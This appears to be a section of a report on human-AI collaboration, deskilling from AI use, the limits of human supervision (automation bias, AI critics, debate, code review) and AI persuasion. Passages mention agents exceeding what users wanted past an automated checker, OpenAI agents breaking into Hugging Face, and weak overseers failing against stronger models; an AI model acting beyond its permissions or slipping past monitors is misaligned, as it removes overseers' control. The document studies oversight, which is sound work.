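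A different arrangement gave a better result. Selin Everett and colleagues (2025) built a chatbot that analysed each case independently of the doctor and then listed where the two agreed and disagreed. Doctors scored 85 per cent when they saw the AI's opinion first and 82 per cent when they gave their own first, compared with 75 per cent using ordinary reference sources. With the chatbot, they did about as well as the AI working alone, but no better.

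Feedback may also matter. In the typical experiment from the 2024 analysis, participants saw about 30 cases in a single session and never learned which answers were right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined all 74 papers and found only ten with conditions in which participants learned the correct answers. When participants got AI explanations but no such feedback, pairs performed worse than their better member by 0.31, but when they got both, pairs performed better by 0.30.

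That second figure comes from only 24 results and could well be zero. None of the studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so something else about the studies may explain the difference. But the idea is sensible, since it is hard to judge an AI's explanation without ever learning whether the AI was right. It would be difficult to apply in a clinic where doctors learn how a patient's illness turned out only months later, if at all.

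The 2026 update also found better results when people and AI did different parts of the work. A Swedish trial of breast screening, reported by Veronica Hernström, Kristina Lång and colleagues (2025), shows how this can work. Normally two radiologists read every scan. In the trial, software scored more than 50,000 women's scans for risk, then sent most scans to one radiologist and the riskiest to two. The clinics found 29 per cent more cancers than in a similar number of women screened the usual way, with 44 per cent fewer readings. This suggests that AI can improve a whole service without each radiologist having to outperform it, but no group had its scans read by software alone, so the trial can't show whether the radiologists were still needed.

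### Human-computer chess teams

Chess has the longest record of people and machines playing as a team. In 1998, a year after losing to IBM's Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played a match against Veselin Topalov in which both men could consult a computer. It ended 3–3, though Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. Kasparov thought the machines had cancelled out his advantage in calculation.

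In 2005 a website held a "freestyle" chess tournament open to any mixture of people and computers. Strong grandmasters entered with computers, but two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won using three ordinary computers. They were skilled at making the programs analyze positions more deeply and at deciding which program to rely on when their recommendations differed. Kasparov (2010) concluded that a weak player with a machine and a good process could beat a strong computer playing alone. For years people cited the tournament as a sign of how AI and human thinking would combine.

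Chess programs then kept improving. Suppose a player teamed with a chess program overrules it ten times, and six of the changes are improvements. If each mistake hurts about as much as each improvement helps, the player is helping the team. When a better program comes out, perhaps only one of the ten changes is still an improvement, and the team would do better if the player stopped overruling the program, even though the player hasn't become any worse at chess.

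In correspondence chess, players have days to think and may use chess programs. Nearly every game between leading players now ends in a draw, which suggests that people may add little to what the programs do. This doesn't prove that they add nothing, since perfect play probably leads to a draw anyway, but it has become very hard for a clever human to gain an edge over an opponent with the same software.

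The AI baseline is rising on other tasks too. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which an AI gets the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. AI systems succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and reached the top of the scale fifteen months later. A scientist who improved on the AI's work in 2024 might add nothing to the same task now.

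Chess differs from most work in that everyone agrees on what counts as winning. A patient may prefer a less effective treatment that lets her stay at home, and a doctor who makes sure the AI takes this into account is useful even without improving its diagnoses. People can therefore still direct AI when a person and an AI together are no more capable than the AI alone, though there is then one less practical reason to keep people involved.

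### More code, a few more releases

A task score can also exaggerate how much AI helps with a whole job. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The tools ranged from autocomplete, which suggests the next few lines, to agents that work on a task without supervision.

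| What developers produced | Level with all the tools, relative to none |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by a bottleneck. Somebody still has to review the code, fit it into the rest of the program and decide when it is ready. They estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one makes up very poorly for a shortage of the other. For a single stage, with both inputs given equal weight for illustration, the relation would be

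output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3),

where A is the amount of code and H is the human effort spent on it. If both start at 1 and AI raises A to 2.8, output rises to only 1.24. Even an unlimited supply of code couldn't raise it above 1.26 unless people also did more, or machines took over the reviewing.

The number of new apps rose moderately in four large app marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four. Many of the additional apps may be poor, or good ones may take time to find an audience. Demirer and colleagues can't tell which from their data, which also exclude software that companies build for their own use. Developers weren't assigned to AI tools at random, so some of the increase in their activity may reflect people adopting AI just as they start a busy project, although the researchers matched users on past activity to reduce this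 problem.

Another estimate of AI's effect on coding is much smaller. *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026) describes a program trained to recognise AI-written code in the work of 160,000 developers. The researchers estimate that AI writes 29 per cent of Python functions in the United States, and that this increases quarterly code contributions by 3.6 per cent. The two studies cover different people, tools and measures, so they don't directly contradict each other, but they do show that little can be inferred from the share of code that AI writes.

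Programmers' own impressions are also a poor guide to how much AI helps them. In 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers working on software they knew well. They took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster. The tools have improved a great deal since. When METR tried to repeat the trial, some developers didn't want to take part if it meant doing half their tasks without AI. Their reluctance suggests some dependence, and it also makes the benefits harder to measure.

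### Practising mathematics with a chatbot

The best-known experiment on what people retain after working with AI took place in a Turkish high school. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) studied nearly a thousand students over four mathematics sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised problems, and then they took a test without help. During practice, one group had their books and notes. A second group could also use a standard chatbot built on GPT-4. A third had the same model set up as a tutor, with the correct solutions, teachers' advice on common mistakes, and instructions to give hints instead of answers.

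| Group | Practice, compared with books and notes | Test without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Standard chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutor version | 127% higher | About the same |

Students with the standard chatbot often just asked for the answer. Although they did better while they had it, they did worse once they lost it, and they didn't think they had learned less. The tutor version avoided most of the harm but produced no clear gain on the test, despite the huge improvement in practice. The practice scores alone would have suggested that both chatbots were teaching mathematics.

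The experiment involved only one school, and students took the tests right after practicing, so the experiment didn't measure what they remembered a month later. The standard chatbot also got the problems right only about half the time. A more accurate one might have taught students more, or given them even less reason to work anything out.

Adults learning something new at work may have the same problem. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026), in research at Anthropic, asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete tasks with a code library they hadn't used before. Half had an AI assistant. The group with AI averaged 50 per cent on a quiz taken immediately afterwards without it, while the other group averaged 67 per cent. The group with AI also didn't complete the tasks significantly faster.

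Programmers' scores seemed to depend on how they used the assistant. Those who asked it to explain ideas, or questioned it about the code it wrote, scored 65 per cent or more, while those who left the work to it scored below 40 per cent. But the programmers chose how to use it, so those who asked questions may have scored higher because they were keener to learn.

### Doctors who got used to AI

The most direct evidence of people losing a skill they already have, rather than learning less, comes from four Polish colonoscopy centres. In a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for growths called adenomas that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021 the centres introduced AI that highlights suspicious areas on the screen, and doctors then used it for some examinations but not others.

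Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after, a drop of 6 percentage points (likely range 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

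The study didn't randomly assign patients to the two periods, and the kind of patients examined without AI may have changed once it was available. The centres were also busier in the later period, with 1,382 examinations including those done with AI, and doctors find less when they are hurried. Adjusting for patients' age, sex and reason for the examination didn't remove the difference, but it can't account for every other way the periods may have differed.

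Three months is also a surprisingly short time for an expert to forget what an adenoma looks like. Perhaps the doctors had got used to waiting for the software's highlight and searched less actively without it. Such a habit might be easy to reverse, but it would be just as bad for a patient examined while the software was down. Retesting the doctors after a few weeks without AI would help separate the two explanations.

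A study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) drew far more attention, though its evidence was much weaker. Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) had 54 people write short essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tools, and recorded their brain activity with electrodes on the scalp. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connections between brain regions, and after the first session 15 of the 18 people in that group couldn't correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had just written.

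Only 18 participants returned for the final session, in which the nine who had used ChatGPT wrote without it and the nine who had worked unaided used it. That is too few to show that ChatGPT weakens the brain, and lower brain activity is expected when a machine writes the sentences. The quotation result fits the idea that people remember less of what they didn't compose. The researchers didn't test whether participants had become worse writers or thinkers in general, though many headlines claimed they had.

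### Designs that build skill

Some ways of using AI leave people with more ability than they had. Greg Kestin and colleagues (2025) compared an AI tutor with a well-taught class in introductory physics at Harvard. Each of 194 students learned one topic in class and another from the tutor at home. The tutor used solutions the teachers had written to guide students one step at a time. Students learned more than twice as much from the tutor as in class, typically in less time. They were tested soon after the lessons, and motivated Harvard students learning two self-contained topics are a favourable case for an AI tutor.

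In 2025, Google DeepMind and the education company Eedi ran a trial in five British secondary schools to test whether learning carried over to new problems. Students who got a mathematics question wrong chatted either with a human tutor or with an AI whose messages a human tutor checked before sending. On the first question of the next topic, 66.2 per cent of the AI-supported students answered correctly, compared with 60.7 per cent of those with a human tutor alone. With only 165 students, the difference could be due to chance. But the tutors approved about three-quarters of the AI's messages with almost no changes, which suggests that a well-designed AI can teach at least as well as they do on this kind of task.

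People can also improve their skills at work without anyone setting out to teach them. A study of 5,179 customer-service agents by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found that AI suggestions raised productivity by 14 per cent on average and by 34 per cent among the least skilled. The AI had learned from the best agents' conversations. When the software unexpectedly went down, agents who had used it for some time still performed better than before it was introduced, so they seem to have learned some of what it suggested. Customer service may suit this kind of learning, because agents read each suggestion, decide whether to use it and soon see how the customer reacts.

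In each of these cases, the learner still did the thinking, or at least had to read and choose. With Bastani's standard chatbot, the quickest way to finish an exercise was to skip the thinking. Employers and software companies can choose between these designs, but a tool that makes people work things out is slower to use, and a customer who wants the job finished may prefer one that doesn't.

### How much AI research Claude "leads"

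Companies that build AI are also its heaviest users. Anthropic has begun to publish a measure of how far its research has moved from using AI as an assistant towards delegating work to it. The measure uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that AI "collaborates" at AL3, doing large chunks of the work under close human direction, and "leads" at AL4, completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

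By this measure, Claude, Anthropic's AI model, led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. The scale records that a person supervises the work but not how well, and work at AL4 is effectively delegated unless the supervisor examines it closely enough to change the result.

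The 26 per cent figure is best treated as a rough estimate. Anthropic calls the index a prototype and, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, built it from internal work records such as Slack messages. The company also acknowledged that its own models made the ratings, so Claude was in effect rating its own role. The rise from under 1 per cent in six months is too large for small errors to explain, but part of it could reflect changes in how staff describe their work.

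METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data between August and October. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos de inteligencia* reports METR's estimate that the company's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a likely range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed around 80 per cent of the acceleration to using AI in research, but was very unsure of that share. It also found that researchers still used the models mainly as assistants, which fits a company where most of the work is at AL3.

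In informal polls on Slack, some employees guessed that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. If they were right about their own tasks, the gap between 12 times and roughly 2 times resembles the gap between lines of code and releases. But they may have misjudged their speed, as METR's 16 developers did.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR said Anthropic had removed from the public report most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to verify but said that publishing the details could help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls, Outside Research Group* (2026).

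All these figures describe what Anthropic produces with Claude. To find out whether its researchers are keeping their own skills, the company would have to test them without AI, as Bastani did with the students, preferably including some new recruits who have never worked without it.

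## How well people can supervise AI

People who supervise an AI system can fail because it produces more than anyone can read, because they trust it and stop checking, or because they can't judge work they couldn't have done themselves.

### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimated that human behaviour conveys about 10 bits of information a second, in tasks as different as typing, memorising digits and solving a Rubik's cube. The estimate counts only choices that change the outcome of the task, such as which key a typist presses, and not how hard they press it.

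*The transmission sense of information* (2008) works out the rate for a fast typist, who produces 120 words a minute, or two a second. An English word has about 4.5 letters on average. Each letter carries at most about 1.3 bits, because the letters before it make it fairly easy to guess. The typist's rate is therefore

2 × 4.5 × 1.3 = 11.7 bits a second.

The senses take in far more information. A cone, one of the eye's colour-sensing cells, produces about 270 bits a second, according to *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons*. The 6 million cones in one eye together produce about 1.6 billion bits a second.

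The gap between the two figures, a billion and ten, is partly due to counting different things. The larger figure covers raw signals, many of them redundant because neighbouring cones in the eye usually respond to the same part of a scene. The smaller one covers only the final choices. The neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski (2025) also objected that the estimate leaves out the fast, mostly unconscious control that keeps a person upright. Jiang (2026) notes in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* that every estimate comes from people using their ordinary bodies, so people may form plans faster than they can act on them.

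These objections matter less for supervision, because balance and raw vision don't help anyone check a report. Suppose an AI agent writes 300,000 words of notes overnight. At 240 words a minute, its supervisor needs about 21 hours to read them. Her reply may be a single bit, "approve" or "reject", so nearly all her time goes into working out which to send.

### Musk's case for brain implants

In a 2024 interview with Lex Fridman, Elon Musk said that the long-term aim of his implant company, Neuralink, is a faster connection between people and AI. He estimated that a person's output averages less than one bit per second over a day. He said that for an AI that communicates at terabits per second, talking to a person would be like talking to a tree. He argued that people and machines could work as one system if they could exchange information much faster.

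Implants have mostly restored abilities that people had lost. Neuralink reported in 2024 that its first patient, who is paralysed, could select targets on a screen at 8 bits a second, compared with about 10 for its own engineers using a mouse. It said in January 2026 that 21 people had joined its trials. Other groups use implants to decode speech. Francis Willett and colleagues (2023) enabled a woman who could no longer speak clearly because of a disease to produce 62 words a minute, though about one word in four was wrong. Nicholas Card and colleagues (2024) got about 97 per cent of words right for a man with the same disease, at about 32 words a minute.

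A rate of 62 words a minute is about 6 bits a second before subtracting for errors, using the same calculation as for the typist. Ordinary conversation, at about 150 words a minute, is nearly 15 bits a second. Jiang's July 2026 review also describes systems that reconstruct the meaning of language a person hears or imagines.

Better implants will probably raise these speeds, but Jiang argues that returns will diminish. An implant may record a huge number of signals, and software can turn some of them into likely words or movements. The person then has to confirm which she means, because several candidate words can be active in her brain at once, and she can prepare a movement and then cancel it. More electrodes improve recording and decoding, but they don't help her decide sooner what to say.

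Caltech's *Thinking Slowly*, an account of Zheng and Meister's work, suggests that people would communicate through an implant at the same 10 bits a second. Angle's company makes implants and would benefit from a higher limit, but in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* he accepts that perception and behaviour seem to stay below 50 bits a second.

An implant that put information into a supervisor's brain would be more useful than one that read her decisions out. Approving a treatment by thought would save a doctor perhaps a second, while reading the patient's results might take her twenty minutes. Jiang doubts that an implant could install a skill such as playing the piano, which depends on the player's hands and practice, but leaves open whether it could supply factual knowledge. No published implant supplies such knowledge. Even if one did, the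 doctor would still have to work out what the facts meant for her patient.

### Ashby's law of requisite variety

W. Ross Ashby, who proposed the intelligence amplifier, also described a limit on control that doesn't depend on speed. He used "variety" for the number of different states something can be in. His law of requisite variety says that a controller needs enough different responses to match the different disturbances it faces. If any one response gives a different result for each disturbance, then

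number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses.

Suppose a greenhouse would be 0 to 5 degrees too warm without cooling, depending on the weather, and its cooler can only be off or lower the temperature by 3 degrees.

| Too warm without cooling | 0° | 1° | 2° | 3° | 4° | 5° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best setting | Off | Off | Off | On | On | On |
| Too warm with it | 0° | 1° | 2° | 0° | 1° | 2° |

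A switch with two settings can reduce the effects of six disturbances to three different temperatures at best. Keeping the temperature exactly right would take six settings. An AI agent can go wrong in far more than six ways, so a supervisor with only two buttons can't correct each error individually.

A supervisor may not need to control everything an AI agent does. If a gardener's plants stay healthy at up to 2 degrees too warm, one switch gives him enough control over the temperature. A supervisor can likewise choose a few outcomes that matter, such as no patient receiving a drug she is allergic to, and ignore how the agent arranges its files. Managers already run companies of thousands of people this way. A stop button is even more powerful, because it deals with many different faults by making the agent do nothing.

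This kind of control works only if the supervisor finds out in time that a chosen outcome is at risk, and if the chosen outcomes include what matters. OpenAI's agents had already broken into Hugging Face when people intervened, and stopping an agent can't undo what it has done. Stopping it can also be unsafe, for instance halfway through an operation.

### Automation bias

Even a supervisor with enough time and the right controls may not check an AI's work. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without adequate checking, even when the advice is wrong. It includes missing a problem because the machine gave no warning.

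Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) tested whether students would catch a computer's mistakes in a simple flight simulator. One group had only the instruments, and the other also had a computer that warned them of events they needed to respond to. The computer was usually right, but it missed a few events that the instruments showed clearly. Students without the computer responded to 97 per cent of those events, and students with it to 59 per cent. When the computer recommended something the instruments contradicted, students followed it about two-thirds of the time.

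Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh (1993) found that people are worse at noticing an automated system's failures when its reliability is constant. Participants monitored a system while doing other tasks. They caught 82 per cent of its failures when its reliability varied, but only 33 per cent when it stayed constant. People supervising an AI system that rarely fails may therefore be paying the least attention when it does fail.

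Experience helps people catch an AI's mistakes, but even experts miss many of them. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Very experienced radiologists rated 82 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45 per cent when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80 and 20 per cent.

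### Shaw and Nave's experiments on "cognitive surrender"

A chatbot can also explain its answer, which may make a wrong answer more convincing. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) defines "cognitive surrender" as adopting an AI's answer as one's own with minimal scrutiny, and distinguishes it from deliberately handing over a step, as someone does with a calculator.

People in one study attempted seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others, always with a short explanation.

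People with access to the chatbot opened it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93 per cent of its correct answers and 80 per cent of its wrong ones. People with access solved 71 per cent of the puzzles when the chatbot was right and 32 per cent when it was wrong, compared with 46 per cent for people working alone. Those with access were also more confident, at 77 out of 100 compared with 65, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

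The 80 per cent figure overstates how gullible people were, because many would have given the chatbot's wrong answers anyway. The fall from 46 to 32 per cent is a better measure of the harm.

In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42 per cent of the wrong advice, compared with 20 per cent in the control group, and also followed slightly more of the correct advice. So people can become more selective, but these participants still solved only 46 per cent of the puzzles on which the chatbot was wrong, compared with 64 per cent of those they had to answer alone.

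Shaw and Nave introduced payment and feedback together, so their experiment can't show which one helped. Two later sets of experiments help separate the effects, though they used different tasks and so aren't exact replications.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss questions with an AI that was always right, right half the time or always wrong. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, the reliable AI later persuaded them 67 per cent of the time and the unreliable one 21 per cent. Without feedback, the always-wrong AI persuaded them 48 per cent of the time and the always-right one 38 per cent. After five conversations, people could barely tell the two apart on their own. The researchers chose questions that people found hard, and the cases a supervisor has to judge may be hard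 too.

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied payment without feedback. They asked people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and gave some of them access to an AI that was nearly always wrong. In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36 per cent of the questions, while those who could consult it declined only 6 per cent. In a later experiment, people won 10 cents for a correct answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and were reminded of this before every question. This raised the share of "I don't know" answers among people with AI from 2 to 8 per cent, compared with 41 per cent among people without AI who faced the same stakes.

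A supervisor who doesn't know whether a plan is safe should say so and ask for help. If an AI's fluent answer makes her feel that she knows, she won't ask. Feedback seems to help with this more than financial incentives do, but many jobs provide it late or never.

### AI critics

A person supervising AI has to understand the work as well as pay attention to it. A hospital manager can read every line of a new drug-dosing program and still miss an error. Practice helps, but people who leave the work to AI may lose the skill they need to check it. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to let people judge work they couldn't do themselves.

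One approach is to have a second AI criticise the first one's work. Nat McAleese and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a model, CriticGPT, to point out errors in code. Reviewers preferred its criticisms to people's in 63 per cent of cases involving naturally occurring bugs. CriticGPT also reported some bugs that didn't exist, but people working with it reported fewer of these than it did alone.

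In December 2025, OpenAI said that developers changed their code after about half of the comments from its automated reviewer. This suggests that many comments were useful, although nobody knows how many bugs the reviewer missed. In 2026, Anthropic published a miss rate for a different kind of checker, which decides whether its programming agent, Claude Code, may carry out an action without asking the user. The checker let through 17 per cent of a small sample of 52 cases from actual use in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

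### Debate between AI systems

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei (2018) proposed having two AI systems argue opposite sides while a person judges. They hoped the debaters could narrow a large question to a small one the judge could settle.

Suppose two systems disagree about the total of 1,024 invoices, and the judge has time to read only one invoice. The first system states the total, then the total for each half of the pile. The two halves must add up to the whole, so if the overall total is wrong, at least one half is wrong too. The second system picks a wrong half, and the first has to split it again. After ten splits, they disagree about a single invoice, and the judge reads it.

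Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) tested debate with human judges, who answered questions about stories they weren't allowed to read. Two AI systems that had the text argued for different answers, and the judges could see which quotations were genuine. The judges were right 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without help. Salman Rahman and colleagues (2025) tested debate on disputed real-world claims about COVID-19 and climate change. People judged claims about 10 per cent more accurately after a debate than after talking to a single AI adviser, but those who began sceptical of mainstream views improved less than others.

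Debate works best if a true claim is easier to defend than a false one. Jones and colleagues found little sign of this when an AI tried to persuade people in conversation. The AI was more persuasive when arguing for the truth only if people were already very confident in their own answer. But participants heard only one side, and in a debate an opponent could have pointed out the AI's errors. The result is therefore stronger evidence against relying on a single AI adviser than against debate.

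Real arguments also don't divide into separate parts as neatly as a pile of invoices does. An honest debater may be fairly sure that a long argument is wrong but unable to find the faulty step. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras (2025) designed a form of debate that avoids this problem under certain mathematical assumptions, but it isn't clear how often real questions meet them.

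Joshua Engels and colleagues (2025) measured how well weaker AI systems oversee stronger ones as the gap in ability grows. They looked at a gap of 400 points on the Elo scale, which in chess gives the stronger player an expected score of about 91 per cent. The weaker overseer succeeded 52 per cent of the time in a debate game, but only 9 to 14 per cent of the time in three others, including one in which it looked for a hidden flaw in code. Games between AI systems are a rough guide to human supervision, but they suggest that a method that works with a small gap may fail with a large one.

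### Splitting a task into checkable parts

Another remedy is to divide a task until each part is easy to check. Jeff Wu and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI had a model summarise short passages of a book, then summarise those summaries until a single summary covered the whole book. People could supervise the model by checking each step against a page or two, without reading the book. Most of the final summaries were still clearly worse than ones people had written.

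Elliot Meyerson and colleagues (2025) took this much further with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves discs between three pegs. With 20 discs, it takes 1,048,575 moves. They gave each move to a separate AI call, repeated the call several times and used the most common answer. The system finished without a mistake. Without this check, an error rate of one per thousand moves would have produced about a thousand errors.

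Every move in that puzzle follows the same simple rules. In a less orderly job, a person who checks 100 parts and judges each correctly 99 per cent of the time has only a 37 per cent chance of judging them all correctly (0.99¹⁰⁰). Errors can also come from how the parts combine. Two drugs may each be safe for a patient but dangerous together, and someone who checks the prescriptions one at a time won't see the danger.

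### Whether a person who relies on AI checks is still in charge

People can still oversee AI when they use other AI to check it, but only if they can tell whether the checker works and can act on what it finds. People already oversee things through instruments and experts. A company's directors, for example, rely on an auditor instead of counting the money themselves, and oversight in nearly all large organisations depends on such checks.

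A supervisor can test an AI that checks another AI's work by planting errors. Software at airports inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray scans to see whether security staff notice them. A hospital could similarly put known mistakes into an AI agent's orders, before any reach a patient, and count how many the checking AI catches. This only tests for the kinds of mistake somebody thought to plant, so the hospital would also need to examine a random sample of real orders closely.

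The checker should also fail in different cases from the system it checks. Suppose an agent makes 100 mistakes and each of two checkers catches 90 per cent of them. About one mistake gets past both checkers if their misses are unrelated, but ten do if the checkers are copies of the same model and miss the same cases. The second copy then makes people more confident in the result without catching any more mistakes.

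The checker's report is also more useful if the manager can verify it. She can look up a claim like "Line 40 uses pounds where it should use kilograms", but she has to take "No problems found" on trust. A summary of her original request could also mislead her, since people in the choice-blindness experiments often accepted altered versions of their own answers. She has delegated the oversight along with the work if she can't test the checker, look up its evidence or overrule it.

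### Code review at one company

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied code review at a software company that used AI heavily, using data on 196,212 changes proposed by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of finished code changes per engineer within a year. The company reached it in the tenth month.

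| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed changes | 1 | 3.1 times as many |
| Developers reviewing them | 1 | 1.5 times as many |
| Changes that any person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes with a reviewer's written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Changes that people approved without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Changes with an automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

These figures imply that the number of changes with a written comment rose about 1.7-fold (3.1 × 21/39), not much more than the number of reviewers did. The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. The number of changes that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. An approval without comment may still be careful, since a good change may need none, but it seems unlikely that reviewers became twice as fast at careful reading.

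Code quality didn't get worse by the measures He and colleagues had. Developers didn't undo a larger share of changes, and they weren't unusually likely to fix a bug soon after a change written by AI. Perhaps the automated reviewers worked well, or much of the earlier human review had achieved little. But the study can't rule out security holes, service failures or code that becomes hard to maintain, because its measures miss them. It also covers only one company, which had unlimited AI budgets.

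When people did review AI-written changes, they seem to have checked them at least as carefully as human-written ones. The AI-written changes drew about 9 per cent more human comments and took about 20 per cent longer to get from first review to completion, after allowing for their size. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code needed 11.8 per cent more rounds of review, though He and colleagues found no such increase. The paper also cites evidence that many AI-written changes on public projects get no review, and that people often steer the agent instead of checking its code independently.

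### How often users approve an agent's requests

An agent that asks permission before each risky action may leave its user in control, depending on how carefully the user checks its requests. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of Claude Code approve 93 per cent of its requests. That could mean they click without reading, or that most requests are harmless. To find out, Anthropic would have to compare approval rates for harmless and harmful requests, because the overall rate doesn't show how often users refuse the dangerous ones.

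The company's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. They seem to have stopped approving each step and started watching for trouble, which may be a better use of limited attention. This works only while they are watching and can recognise trouble.

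### Laws that require human oversight

Because automated decisions carry risks, many governments require a person to review them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies. He concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask, because they follow an algorithm's bad advice, override its good advice and can't reliably judge its quality.

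Green's second criticism is that these rules can make things worse. If a welfare office wants to use an unreliable program to detect fraud, requiring an official to approve each case makes the program look safe enough to adopt. When the program wrongly flags someone, the official takes the blame, although the managers who bought it and the company that built it had far more influence over the result.

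The European Union's AI Act tries to address part of this problem. It will require providers to design high-risk systems so that supervisors can understand their limits, override them and stop them, and it mentions automation bias. But telling people about a bias doesn't remove it. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, money and immediate feedback reduced the harm but didn't eliminate it, and few officials get either.

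Green would keep people involved in decisions, but he would require an agency to first justify using an algorithm at all and show by experiment that its staff can oversee it as the agency claims. The agency could go ahead only after the public had a chance to examine that evidence. The welfare office, for example, would have to give officials past cases, some with known errors by the program, and count how many errors they catch. If they catch few, their signatures offer little protection, and the office would have to change the program or how officials work with it, or give up the plan.

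## How AI and competition can weaken human direction

An AI system that helps people pursue their goals can also change those goals, because people use the same systems for advice, news and company. Even an official who catches every error a program makes has to decide what counts as an error, and she may ask a chatbot to help her decide. A firm or government that knows exactly what it wants may still hand decisions to machines to keep up with rivals that have done so.

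### AI against expert human persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which people exchanged messages with an AI system or a human persuader. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Software assigned partners at random, and participants were not told whether theirs was a person. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

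The human persuaders, except for a baseline group of ordinary online workers, competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, also chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing.

| Persuader | Shift in agreement, compared with control |
|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
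| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI systems | About 13 points |

The coached debaters had practised against the AI and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their improvement was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. These limits also cut the number of checkable factual claims it made per conversation from about 37 to 12.

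In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The human persuaders came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, they increased the average donation by about 7p, and the AI increased it by about 21p.

Most of this influence faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations. The AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

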